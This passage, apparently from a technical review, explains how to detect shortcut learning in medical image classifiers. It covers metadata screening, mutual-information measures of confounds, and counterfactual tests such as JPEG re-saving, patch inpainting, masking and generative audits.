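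To test whether compression explained the differences between classes, Rodrigues and colleagues split the patches into fine and coarse detail. JPEG blocks create abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which belong mostly to the fine detail. The researchers then used a classifier to identify the tissue from distortion scores alone. On the published dataset, it correctly identified 55.4% of the original patches, 40.0% of those with only fine detail and 56.7% of those with only coarse detail. They conclude that compression is not the main reason the classes are so easy to tell apart.

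The test supports a narrower conclusion, that the distortion scores contain plenty of information that doesn't depend on sharp block edges, because removing fine detail did not lower the accuracy. But the fine detail was informative too, since 40.0% is still far above the 14% from always guessing the most common tissue. Fine detail includes both real tissue texture and JPEG damage, which the filter can't separate. JPEG also rounds the coarse patterns in each block, so some of its effects remain after the fine detail is removed.

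The classifier in this test also received only summary scores, whereas a neural network receives every pixel and could use compression traces that the scores miss. Colour statistics alone are enough to classify about four patches in five correctly, though part of that accuracy comes from the tissue itself. These experiments give no comparable figure for JPEG compression. Measuring it would require patches of the same tissue compressed at different settings, so that the tissue could not explain a change in the network's output.

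## Screening a dataset before training

The blue tint and the block patterns in the colorectal tissue patches were there before anyone trained a network on them. Developers can look for faults like these before they build a model, and anyone who doubts a published accuracy figure can do the same if the dataset is public. The steps are:

1. Record what each original file contains about how the image was taken and stored.
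2. Count the diagnoses for each camera, year, image size and so on.
3. Train a simple model to predict the diagnosis from these attributes alone, without any pixels.
4. Train a network to predict each attribute from the pixels, and check how well it does after accounting for the diagnosis.
5. Rank the attributes by their link to the diagnosis and their visibility in the image, and test the finished model for those at the top.

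The first three steps take little computing and often settle whether a dataset is usable.

### What each file reveals

| What to record | Where to find it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, model, protocol, exposure settings | DICOM header | The machine and how staff used it |
| Camera, software, white balance | A photograph's metadata | The camera or phone, and any editing program |
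| Date | Metadata, sometimes the file name | Different periods for cases and controls, or a change of equipment |
| Width, height, bits per pixel | Any image file | The source collection or export program |
| File size | Any file | The strength of compression, but also the amount of detail in the picture |
| Quantization table, colour resolution | JPEG files | The camera or program that last saved the file |
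| Colour profile (instructions for displaying the colours) | Some image files | The camera or editing program |
| File name, folder, patient number | The dataset's own organisation | The sub-collection, or the order in which patients joined |

DICOM headers usually contain the most information about how an image was acquired. *The Protocol Genome A Self Supervised Learning Framework from DICOM Headers* (2025) gives examples such as the manufacturer, model, protocol name, tube voltage, slice thickness and MRI timing settings. Photographs tend to have less, though *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* notes that a record of the white balance can help correct for the lighting.

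This inventory has to come from the original files, because re-saving a JPEG replaces its quantization table, and converting the colorectal patches to TIFF left no table at all. Dividing file size by the number of pixels removes the effect of image dimensions, but a textured lesion still takes more data to store than smooth skin at the same compression setting, so a link between file size and diagnosis could come from the disease.

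Header fields are often missing or wrong. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that only 12,580 of 22,274 series descriptions (56.5%) gave the direction of the view. Relying on these descriptions would have mislabelled 364 side views as frontal ones. Files with missing fields should be kept, and "missing" should be treated as a separate value, because it can identify the source of an image. For example, one hospital may delete the manufacturer's name before sharing its images while another leaves it in.

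The copy of the dataset may also be incomplete. For *Label leakage through file headers* (2026), a study of public mammography datasets, the local copy of one collection had only one file in a folder that holds 387 images in the public archive. The folder was for mammograms with one grade on the scale radiologists use to rate suspicion of cancer, so the missing images would have distorted any count of diagnoses.

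### Counting diagnoses for each attribute

The next step is to make a table for each attribute, with one row per value and one column per diagnosis. In the two-camera dataset, the row for camera A would show 80 diseased and 20 healthy patients, and the row for camera B would show the reverse. If the disease is rare, the percentage of diseased patients in each row is easier to read than the counts.

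Such a table shows a serious problem in CMMD, a public collection of mammograms with two parts, D1 and D2. According to *Label leakage through file headers*, 50.9% of D1 is malignant, compared with 98.4% of D2. The prefix that identifies the part predicts malignancy with an AUROC of 0.775, almost as high as the camera-reading model's 0.80. The collection's makers had described the two parts openly. The tumour's molecular subtype is recorded for 97.9% of D2 and none of D1, which suggests that D2 patients were chosen because they had cancer.

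A network never sees the prefix, so the figure is a problem only if images from the two parts look different. Image size can't distinguish the two parts, because all 5,202 images measure 2,294 by 1,914 pixels, and a model given only the dimensions scored exactly 0.50. A check based on image texture scored 0.6275, just above the study's limit of 0.60. That result prompted the search that found the much stronger link with the sub-collection, which a check of dimensions alone would have missed.

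Clinical practice can link how an image was acquired to the diagnosis, even with careful data collection. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* gives the example of interstitial lung disease, in which the tissue around the air sacs becomes inflamed or scarred. Patients suspected of having it may get a scan protocol optimised to confirm the diagnosis, while everyone else gets a general one. The protocol then predicts the disease in any accurate record of the hospital's work.

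*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* explains that diagnoses may well vary with patients' age, but the choice of slide scanner should not. A table of scanner against age can therefore reveal a fault in how the dataset was assembled, even without looking at the diagnoses.

### A model without pixels

Tables that compare diagnosis with one attribute at a time can miss a link that involves two attributes together. Suppose camera A photographed 50 diseased patients in 2022 and 50 healthy ones in 2023, while camera B photographed 50 healthy patients in 2022 and 50 diseased ones in 2023. Each camera and each year has 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients, so both tables look balanced, but the camera and year together determine the diagnosis.

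Some simple models can find such combinations when trained on all the recorded attributes together. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can learn that camera A indicates disease in 2022 and health in 2023. A plain logistic regression can't, because it gives each attribute a fixed weight whatever the others are. *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* trained a random forest on the patients' age, sex and ethnicity and the type, angle, slice thickness and sequence of each scan, but no images, to find out how much an image model could add.

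Mixing patient details with scan settings in one model makes the result harder to interpret. In CMMD, age alone predicts malignancy with an AUROC of 0.683, and with 0.674 within D1. Breast cancer becomes more common with age, so part of this association is medically expected. Training one model on patient details and another on acquisition attributes separates the two kinds of information, though some fields contain both. For example, CT scanners commonly raise the tube current for larger patients, so the current reflects the patient's build as well as the machine.

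The choice of fields also depends on the purpose. *Meta-CLIP* (2026) describes a diagnostic model that learns from acquisition metadata along with images and reports. For CT, the model uses only seven fields about the scanner and its settings, because demographic details and an unrestricted set of header fields can also encode how common a disease is or how an institution labels its images. Screening is meant to find such associations, so it should include every field that might leak the diagnosis. *Label leakage through file headers*, for example, tests the serial number in the patient identifier, which could predict the diagnosis if a hospital enrolled its patients with cancer first and its healthy volunteers later.

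The mammography study's warning threshold for the acquisition model, an AUROC of 0.60, is a convention, and whether a score near it differs from chance depends on the number of patients. With 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients, a model with no information would score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples. With 500 of each, the range shrinks to between 0.46 and 0.54. Repeating the whole procedure a few hundred times, with the diagnoses reshuffled each time, gives the chance range for a particular dataset and model. All images of one patient should stay on the same side of each split, or the model may identify patients by their combination of settings.

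A high warning level doesn't measure how much of an image model's accuracy comes from confounds. In the hip fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues, hospital variables alone scored 0.89 and the image model scored 0.78. The difference between those scores is meaningless, and only a test on matched patients showed that the image model had no measurable skill left. A low warning level doesn't clear a dataset either, because the screening model can't use variables that nobody recorded.

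### Measuring the link in bits

To compare attributes as different as a camera and a date, Pavlak and colleagues measure utility as *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing an attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. If *A* is the attribute and *Y* the diagnosis, then

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a diagnosis with two possible values, one of which has probability *p*,

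H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. A diagnosis that is equally likely to be positive or negative has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain diagnosis has an entropy of 0.

In the two-camera dataset, half of the patients are diseased, so H(*Y*) is 1 bit. Among camera A's patients, 80% are diseased, so the entropy of *Y* is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.72 bits. It is the same among camera B's patients, because 20% of them are diseased. The camera's utility is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

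That may seem little for an attribute that gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time. Mutual information rises slowly at first, so weak but harmful links produce very small numbers. For two groups of equal size:

| Camera A's share of the diseased and of the healthy | AUROC from the camera alone | Utility (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 62.5% and 37.5% | 0.625 | 0.05 |
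| 80% and 20% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 1 |

The third row corresponds to the weakest association at which Bender and colleagues saw bias in their photoacoustic classifier, so a utility of 0.05 can matter when a network can easily recognise the device.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a small association. *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer’s disease dementia assessment* reports a mutual information of 0.010 between diagnosis and scanner manufacturer and 0.065 between diagnosis and research centre, and describes both as negligible. With two centres of equal size and two diagnoses, 0.065 bits would mean that about 65% of patients at one centre had the disease, compared with 35% at the other. The comparison is rough because the study had four diagnostic categories and more than two centres, but I would be slower to dismiss the figure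 for research centre than the one for manufacturer.

Attributes with many values also score above zero by chance. If 1,000 images came from 40 centres with no link to a diagnosis with two possible values, the measured utility would still average about 0.03 bits, compared with less than 0.001 bits for two cameras. A file name unique to each image would have the highest possible utility, but that score would not indicate a confound. Pavlak and colleagues therefore adjust their scores for chance and rescale them so that the maximum is 1.

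### Checking whether the pixels reveal the attribute

A strong link does no harm if the image contains no trace of the attribute. To measure detectability, Pavlak and colleagues train a network to predict the attribute from the image. They divide the dataset into three parts and train on two at a time, so that each image gets a prediction from a network that did not learn from it. They then calculate the *conditional mutual information* between the real attribute *A* and the prediction *Â*, given the diagnosis *Y*:

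CMI(*A*; *Â* | *Y*) = H(*Â* | *Y*) − H(*Â* | *A*, *Y*)

In words, this is how much the real camera tells you about the network's guess when you already know the diagnosis.

In the two-camera dataset, a network that recognises only the disease names camera A for every diseased patient and camera B for every healthy one, and is right 80% of the time. The mutual information between its guesses and the real camera is 0.28 bits. Conditioned on the diagnosis, it is 0, because the network makes the same guess for every patient with the same diagnosis. A network that recognised the camera perfectly would reach a conditional mutual information of 0.72 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the camera that remains once the diagnosis is known.

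In the experiment with invented labels, networks seemed to detect an artefact that nobody had inserted. After conditioning, every confidence interval for detectability included zero.

The method fails when camera and disease are perfectly linked. If camera A photographed all the diseased patients and camera B all the healthy ones, the camera doesn't vary within either group, so the conditional mutual information is 0 however easy it is to identify the camera from the images. This dataset also has the highest possible utility, so a developer who looked only at detectability would accept a dataset with the worst possible confounding. Further screening can't separate the camera from the disease in such data.

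Conditioning also assumes that the disease affects the image, as it does when a biopsy supplies the diagnosis. Conditioning can mislead if the label comes from someone who read the image. Suppose doctors label a mole suspicious if it looks irregular or if the image came from the specialist's camera. Any regular-looking mole with that label must have been photographed with the specialist's camera. Among moles labeled suspicious, a network could therefore use shape to guess the camera, even if the camera left no trace in the image. When labels are based on the image, Drenkow and colleagues measure detectability without conditioning. When it is unclear whether they are, they calculate it both ways.

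Even among malignant lesions, a network could tell two clinics apart by disease if the clinics see different kinds of cancer. Conditioning on the specific diagnosis, rather than on a coarse label such as "malignant", would help if there are enough images of each diagnosis.

### Tests with planted artefacts

Pavlak and colleagues tested their method on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermatoscope images from two sites. They removed repeated pictures of the same lesion, which left 7,387 images, and grouped the seven diagnostic categories into malignant and benign. They added the artefacts themselves, so they knew which images had them and could make counterfactual versions.

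The compression experiment used JPEG quality 30, which is low enough to leave visible damage. The networks had learned to treat compression as evidence of cancer, so their AUROC fell below 0.5 on a test set where the link was reversed and compressed images were always benign.

Another experiment checked whether conditioning made the method blind to real artefacts. The researchers added random noise that had no relation to what the images showed, so the plain AUROC for spotting the noise was a fair standard of comparison:

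| Strength of the noise (standard deviation) | AUROC for spotting it | Detectability after conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.997 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | −0.0004 |
| None | 0.52 | −0.00005 |

Some values are slightly negative because the scores are adjusted for chance. To test whether a low score was real, the researchers compared it with scores from data in which they had swapped attribute values between similar images. Swapping destroys any trace of the attribute but keeps its link with the diagnosis. At a noise strength of 0.01, detectability was only 0.050 but ranked at the very top of the shuffled scores, so a small detectability can be real, as can a small utility.

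The researchers then tested 36 combinations of artefact and association strength. For each, they compared AUROC on a test set with the same association as the training data and on one with the association reversed. The screening flagged 32 combinations. The four it missed all involved compression at quality 90, which had no practical effect on the diagnostic networks either, with an average AUROC change of −0.0003.

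Higher utility was generally associated with a larger loss. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones caused larger losses, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. These results support using both the utility and detectability scores to set priorities.

Quality 90 may not always be harmless. Ramos and colleagues found that some encoders could distinguish between qualities of 75, 85 and 95, which are all mild compression. A negative result applies only to the network and image size that produced it, so the screening network should be at least as sensitive to fine detail as the planned diagnostic model. *SHORTKIT-ML* addresses the same weakness by running several detectors on a model's embeddings and giving more weight to findings that several detectors share.

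### Two skin-lesion collections

Pavlak and colleagues screened HAM10000 without planting a confound and found that the main concern was the source of the image. It was more strongly linked to malignancy and easier to detect than skin colour, rulers or purple ink marks, which followed in that order. They left age, sex and the lesion's location out of the ranking because these matter clinically.

ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes how a link between image source and diagnosis arises in a skin-cancer dataset from two clinics. One clinic mainly treated high-risk patients, while the other was a general practice with far fewer cancers. They used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers in its pictures. "Source" therefore reflects the patients and the staff's habits as well as the camera, so a high score for it doesn't establish that the camera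 is the cause.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues extended the method to other kinds of data under the name G-AUDIT. Their 2025 preprint covers the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, a public skin-lesion collection. For each diagnosis, they trained a separate network to predict an attribute from the image, so that the network could not rely on differences between diagnoses. The year, image height and image width carried the highest risk, each with a utility of about 0.05 and a detectability between about 0.86 and 0.89. The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, as ICT Health reports.

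An image's height doesn't describe the skin, but it can help identify where the image came from. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* explains that ISIC 2019 pools several collections, including HAM10000. According to *FedSwin-LHTP*, every HAM10000 image measures 600 by 450 pixels, while sizes in ISIC 2019 range from 540 by 576 to 4,499 by 6,748. Ordinary moles make up 67% of HAM10000 and a little over half of ISIC 2019, so they must be less common in the other sources. Height, width and year therefore probably all reflect the mixture of sources, and their utilities shouldn't be added together.

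The networks recognised the original image size even though the researchers had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing a 600 by 450 image to a square makes a round mole a quarter narrower than it is tall, while an image that was already square keeps its proportions. Differences in noise, sharpness or the dark border may also have helped.

Drenkow and colleagues tested how wrong a model could be at a given utility, such as 0.05. They stamped images with an artificial mark that a network could not miss, varied the mark's utility, and measured how much AUROC the diagnostic networks lost when the mark's link with the diagnosis reversed. At the utility of year, height and width, the loss was about 0.2, enough to lower a model's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.70.

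This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because the artificial mark is perfectly detectable and a new clinic is unlikely to reverse the link for every patient. The loss should be smaller if image size carries no information at the new clinic, and no loss would appear if the test images came from the same mixture of sources as the training images.

### What screening can miss

Screening covers only the attributes chosen for it. The ISIC 2019 audit included age, sex, skin colour, the lesion's location on the body, year, height and width, but not compression. ISIC distributes the training images as JPEG files, so their quantization tables would be easy to add.

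Other attributes are not recorded in any field. Pavlak and colleagues could screen HAM10000 for rulers and ink only because they had metadata from other researchers. The Jerusalem Post describes a network that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians' ink markings were visible. Zech and colleagues discovered the inverted images and distinctive text at Mount Sinai only by looking at the radiographs. Viewing a few hundred images side by side, grouped by diagnosis and then by source, is an easy addition to any automatic check. Jiménez-Sánchez (2025) describes a living review, a regularly updated online catalogue that links public medical imaging datasets to later research about them. Such a catalogue may save others from rediscovering a known flaw.

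Once metadata is removed, the person screening a dataset can no longer read which device took each image, but a network can still detect differences between devices in the pixels. Websites often delete a photograph's camera details, and hospitals may shift each patient's dates by a random interval to protect privacy, so the real year can't be recovered from the header. The screener can sometimes use image dimensions and quantization tables to group images roughly by source. If the images have also been resized and re-saved with one program, only the original institution can identify which machine took each one.

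Missing patient identifiers can cause a different error, making an image's year or size seem easier to detect than it is. If pictures of one person fall into several parts of the data, a network may recognise the skin and recall the year or image size that went with it. *Design of a feature-optimized hybrid CNN–Transformer model for melanoma-vs.-non-melanoma classification* could not split ISIC 2019 by patient because the dataset's records did not identify the patient for every image.

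Hidden acquisition differences may inflate a model's test accuracy. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* examined 13 clinical datasets covering 207,487 patients, including radiographs, CT scans, heart tracings and written records. Conventional testing overestimated accuracy on outside data by 20% on average, which the study attributes to shortcuts from how hospitals acquired the data. The study's own measure of acquisition bias predicted performance on outside data to within 4% on average, which suggests that acquisition contributed to the gap, though real differences between patients could also account for part of it.

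A model trained on the dataset might use a flagged attribute to make its diagnosis, but two networks trained on the same images may differ in whether they do. To find out whether a particular model uses the attribute, one has to change it in the input images and see whether the diagnosis changes.

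## Testing a trained model by altering its images

The most direct way to test for a shortcut is to compare a model's predictions on two versions of one picture that differ only in the suspected attribute. The altered version is called a *counterfactual image*. Both versions show the same patient with the same disease, so a model that relied only on the disease should score them about the same. Comparing groups of patients is less reliable, because people photographed with different cameras may also differ in age, skin or illness.

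### Adding and removing coloured patches

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used skin-lesion images from the ISIC archive. Coloured calibration patches appeared beside the lesion in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The researchers trained a standard network on 80% of the images and altered the rest in two ways. They removed patches from benign images by inpainting, in which a second network fills the gap with plausible skin. They also pasted patches into 361 malignant images, leaving out any in which the patch would have overlapped the lesion.

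They then repeated both tests on a second classifier, which they had trained after painting the patches out of the training images. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly:

| Test images | Original classifier | Classifier trained without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with their patch | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Benign, patch painted out | 78.8 | 99.3 |
| Malignant, unaltered | 88.6 | 83.9 |
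| Malignant, patch pasted in | 19.1 | 51.2 |

The original classifier missed about four in five cancers when a patch was beside the lesion. To test whether the editing itself caused the errors, the team inpainted random areas of images that had no patch. Sensitivity fell only from 90.2% to 87.0%, and specificity rose slightly. They also inpainted the areas of the malignant images where the patches had been inserted. This did not produce the same large drops in score, so the patches were responsible, rather than the skin they covered.

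The second classifier was trained on images without patches, yet pasting patches into images still lowered its sensitivity by 33 percentage points, nearly half the original classifier's drop. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches were too unlike its training images. An unfamiliar object can evidently disrupt a model that couldn't have learned it as a shortcut, so not all of the original classifier's drop should count as shortcut learning. Removing patches had almost no effect on the second classifier, which makes the removal test easier to interpret here.

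The study also shows that comparing images with and without patches can overstate the patches' effect. The original classifier correctly labelled 99.9% of the benign images with patches but only 53.7% of those without, a gap of 46 points. Painting out the patches lowered its accuracy by only 21 points. The researchers think patches may have appeared more often beside lesions that were clearly benign, which would explain the rest of the gap.

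### Re-saving images with the other group's settings

Researchers can't remove JPEG compression from an image, but they can test its effect on a model by re-saving the image. They make two copies of each test image, one saved with the settings typical of the other diagnosis and one, as a control, with the settings typical of its own. Both copies go through an extra save, so a difference in the model's output between them comes from the settings.

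In an invented example, one clinic saved its malignant images coarsely and another saved its benign images finely. The table gives the average predicted probability of cancer for two models. All the figures are invented:

| Model | Images | Re-saved with own group's setting (control) | Re-saved with other group's setting | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Malignant | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| First | Benign | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
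| Second | Malignant | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Second | Benign | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |

The first model's scores move towards the diagnosis associated with the new setting. It gives malignant images lower malignancy scores when they are sharper, which is hard to explain except by a shortcut. The second model does worse on coarse images, both malignant and benign. Coarse saving lowers its score for malignant images from 0.80 to 0.70 and raises its score for benign ones from 0.20 to 0.30. This suggests sensitivity to image quality rather than a shortcut.

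If heavy JPEG compression raises the scores of all images, a third explanation is possible. Block edges might resemble a sign of cancer, such as an irregular border, and so raise scores even when the training data had no link between compression and diagnosis. Researchers could measure how much of the shift has this cause by training a comparison model on images with the same mix of compression settings in both groups, then running the same test on it.

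The test works best on lightly compressed originals. If the malignant images exist only as heavily compressed files, re-saving them at high quality leaves most of the old compression trace in place, so the shift in that half of the test will be too small, though the benign half still works. Copying the quantization tables from each group's files is safer than relying on a quality number, because programs define quality numbers differently. Images should be resized after re-saving if the model's usual inputs are prepared in that order.

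A well-controlled example comes from outside medicine. Detectors of AI-generated pictures learn from datasets in which the real photographs are usually JPEG files and the generated pictures are PNG files. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports that detectors more often classified the generated pictures in one such dataset as real after JPEG compression, even at a quality of 95. This result alone did not show that the detectors relied on compression differences, because compressing the pictures might also have destroyed the marks that distinguish them from real photographs.

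So the researchers also compressed real photographs that had been stored without loss, which contained no such marks to destroy. One detector recognised 80.45% of them as real when they were uncompressed, 94.84% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Compression made the detector more accurate on these photographs because it had learned to treat compression as one sign that an image was real. In a diagnostic model, the equivalent warning sign would be a group of patients whose scores improve as their images get worse.

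That sign can appear even when a detector has not learned the dataset's shortcut. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors that had not been trained on real and generated pictures, so they could not have learned it. The AUROC of one detector still rose by 0.022 under strong compression. After the study re-saved every picture at quality 95 to remove the format difference, the rise shrank to 0.011, and pictures from a single generator accounted for almost all of the remaining rise. Part of the effect had come from the test files themselves, which is a reason to give all the images a common starting format where possible.

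In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked whether re-saving tests respond to the cause they are meant to detect. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each category of everyday photographs and varied the share of each category's training pictures that had its setting. With no link between setting and category, the trained networks could hardly recognise the settings. As the link grew stronger, the networks' classification accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link and fell on the original test pictures. The re-saving test, in which a picture shares its setting with either the right or the wrong categories, also showed more interference.

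The same networks also became better at recognising resizing and the make of camera, although the researchers manipulated only compression. A model that fails a re-saving test may therefore be using other traces too. Passing the test shows only that the model is robust at the settings tried, since Pavlak and colleagues found a large effect at quality 30 but a negligible one at quality 90.

### Photographing the same patients twice

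For a camera, the closest equivalent is to photograph each patient with both devices in the same room, within minutes, so that neither the lesion nor the lighting changes. Half of the patients should start with one camera and half with the other. The group should include people with and without the disease, because a model that uses the camera as a shortcut should shift its predictions for both towards the diagnosis associated with that camera.

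The control is a second photograph taken with the same camera, because small changes in angle and focus also alter a model's score. Suppose the score differs by 0.03 on average between two photographs from one camera, and by 0.15 between photographs from different cameras. Most of the 0.15 difference then comes from the change of camera. If camera A also gives consistently higher scores, and it took most of the pictures of diseased patients in the training data, the model has probably learned a shortcut.

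Published medical studies with this design appear to be rare. One obstacle for radiographs is that a second exposure means a second dose of radiation. Ramos and colleagues collected a close substitute, paired smartphone and digital camera pictures, though these show everyday objects and scenes. Stojnić and colleagues used the pairs to test networks trained on three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures. The link between subject matter and camera details was strong in one set, natural in another and weak in the third. The networks trained with the strongest link were consistently the most affected by the type of camera, and those trained with the weakest link tended to be the least affected. A network's sensitivity to cameras therefore depends partly on its training data, and testing networks on pictures of the same scene from different cameras can reveal differences in that sensitivity.

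When a second photograph is impossible, developers can simulate the other device. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds random noise across whole images to imitate the effects of acquisition devices and scanning protocols. The noise is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data but equally common in both diagnostic groups in the test data, so a model that relies on it loses accuracy.

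Simulated noise is simpler than the traces a real device leaves, which come from its sensor, lens and software together. The altered image also keeps the original camera's traces, so it resembles a mixture of two cameras' images rather than an image from the second camera. A change in the model's score shows that the model is sensitive to the simulated property. If the score stays the same, the model may still be using something that the simulation left out.

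### Hiding the lesion, the lungs or the optic disc

Developers who don't suspect a particular artefact can hide the part of the image that a doctor would need for a diagnosis. If a model still recognises a melanoma when a black shape covers the lesion, it must be getting information from elsewhere.

Training a new model on masked images shows whether the parts left visible contain information that predicts the diagnosis. To find out whether a model already trained on unmasked images can use that information, researchers can run it on masked ones. The early experiments took the first approach. Bissoto and colleagues trained melanoma classifiers on skin images without the lesion in 2019, and Hemelings and colleagues obtained good results from retinal photographs without the optic disc. *Mask of Truth* describes both studies and points out that each used the same kind of masked image for training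 and testing. It also cites work by Haynes and colleagues in which COVID-19 classifiers could still separate healthy from unhealthy chest radiographs after the lungs had been removed.

*Mask of Truth* combined the two approaches on 93,203 chest radiographs from the Spanish PadChest dataset. Networks trained and tested on images with a black rectangle over the lungs reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 and 0.60, so these three variables don't explain the whole result.

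For all five conditions in the study, the networks trained on complete radiographs did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. On the lung-only images, their AUROC was near or below 0.5 for some conditions, including pneumonia.

The mask may have left some clinical information visible, which has to be checked before the equipment is blamed. Fluid collects at the edges of the lungs, and the heart lies partly outside them. A radiology resident therefore read some of the masked images for the study. They contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which a mask that follows the outline of the lungs doesn't hide. The networks were evidently using information that the resident could not, which might include faint signs of disease as well as traces of the machine.

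Results from another hospital seem to support the second possibility. Networks trained on images with the lungs masked scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on American radiographs, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on complete images. But the American radiographs were complete, so the networks trained on masked images were also tested on a kind of image that was not in their training data.

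Accuracy that persists after masking is strong evidence that a model doesn't need the anatomy it is supposed to assess, but identifying the cue it uses instead takes further tests. The researcher can also introduce a cue by accident, because the mask's outline may reveal the size or shape of the hidden organ. A rectangle reveals less than a precise outline, and a mask with the same shape and size in every image reveals nothing about the patient.

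The study's glaucoma experiment, on 1,345 retinal photographs from three cameras, shows how much a mask can affect the results. The AUROC was 0.44, no better than chance, when a rectangle covered the optic disc, and 0.78 for a network given only the disc. These results would be expected from a model that uses the right structure. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two groups, the disc-only network's AUROC rose to 1.00. The network was responding to the size of the opening, and disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

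A loss of accuracy when the lesion is masked is weak evidence that a model ignores the shortcut for other reasons too. Compression and sensor noise affect the lesion as well as the background, so masking the lesion also removes part of the shortcut. A large black shape is also unlike anything in the training images and may disrupt the model whatever features it normally uses. A model might also need the lesion and the shortcut together, as in the earlier example where it classified two identical lesions differently because of the camera.

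The reverse test, hiding the background, is similarly ambiguous. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found the best average AUROC (79.4%) with complete radiographs, and worse classification when everything except a tight area around the lungs was masked. *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2020) also found significantly worse results after removing all the background from skin images. The background could have contained shortcuts, but it also contained useful information, such as the normal skin colour to compare a lesion with. Good accuracy on the lesion alone doesn't rule out a device shortcut either, because the device's noise is in those pixels too.

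Accuracy is a poor measure for any of these tests when most cases have the same diagnosis. *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020) reports that accuracy stayed between 81% and 82.7% regardless of the size of the mask. If about four in five lesions had the same diagnosis, a model that always guessed that diagnosis would be about as accurate, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

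Replacing the background avoids leaving a black shape in the image. *CAMEO* (2026) kept the lesion but replaced the surrounding skin with a dark synthetic tone, and a baseline classifier's prediction changed in the illustrated examples. This shows that the surroundings can affect the prediction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of skin tone, because weaker lighting or a different exposure setting could also darken the background.

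### Letting a generator find the differences

All of these tests require someone to suspect an attribute first. Researchers can use generative models, which produce new images, to search for differences that nobody has proposed. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used such models to audit five skin-cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps and a reproduction of a well-known academic model.

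For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator to make two versions of a lesion image, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant. The training rewarded realistic images that stayed close to the original, and the researchers modified an existing method so that the generator would change only features that affected the classifier's score. They then discarded failed or visibly flawed images. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which, and described every difference they noticed in their own words.

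The dermatologists most often noted darker pigment in the lesion, which is a medically sensible difference. But they also noted changes in hair, skin texture and the colour of the surrounding skin. For one classifier, one version had a pinker background in 42% of the pairs of dermatoscope images. The tint often covered the whole picture evenly, as a change in lighting or white balance would.

To check this finding without a generator, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 real images by a fixed formula and ran all five classifiers again. As with the generated pairs, the academic model gave pinker images lower cancer scores, while an app called Scanoma gave them higher ones. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17. Cameras apply similar colour corrections, so a classifier could assess the same lesion differently if it were photographed on a phone with a different white balance.

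The check matters because a generator can leave its own traces. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* found that experts could not distinguish generated colour photographs of the retina from real ones but could recognise generated cross-sectional retinal scans more often than chance. A classifier might detect such traces even when experts can't. Showing two generated versions side by side, as DeGrave and colleagues did, reduces the problem because both have been through the generator.

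The audit shows that colour affects the classifiers, but not why they came to depend on it. DeGrave and colleagues suspect irrelevant differences in how the training images were taken or processed, but they could not confirm this from the classifiers alone. Their generators also could not separate a darker skin tone from dimmer lighting. They acknowledge that the method reveals little about features that are rare in the images, such as coloured patches, and that people may overlook patterns that only AI uses. Compression is an obvious candidate for such a pattern, because a dermatologist comparing two pictures by eye is unlikely to report a difference in quantization.

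### Why heat maps can't clear a model

Heat maps, the usual way to look for shortcuts in a trained model, are poorly suited to shortcuts that cover the whole image. JPEG texture overlaps the mole, so a bright spot on the mole could mean the model is using the mole itself or the texture.

The arithmetic of one common method, Grad-CAM, makes the problem concrete. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, set it out for a widely used type of network that divides a radiograph into a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell contributes an amount of evidence, and

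score = average of the 100 cells + a constant

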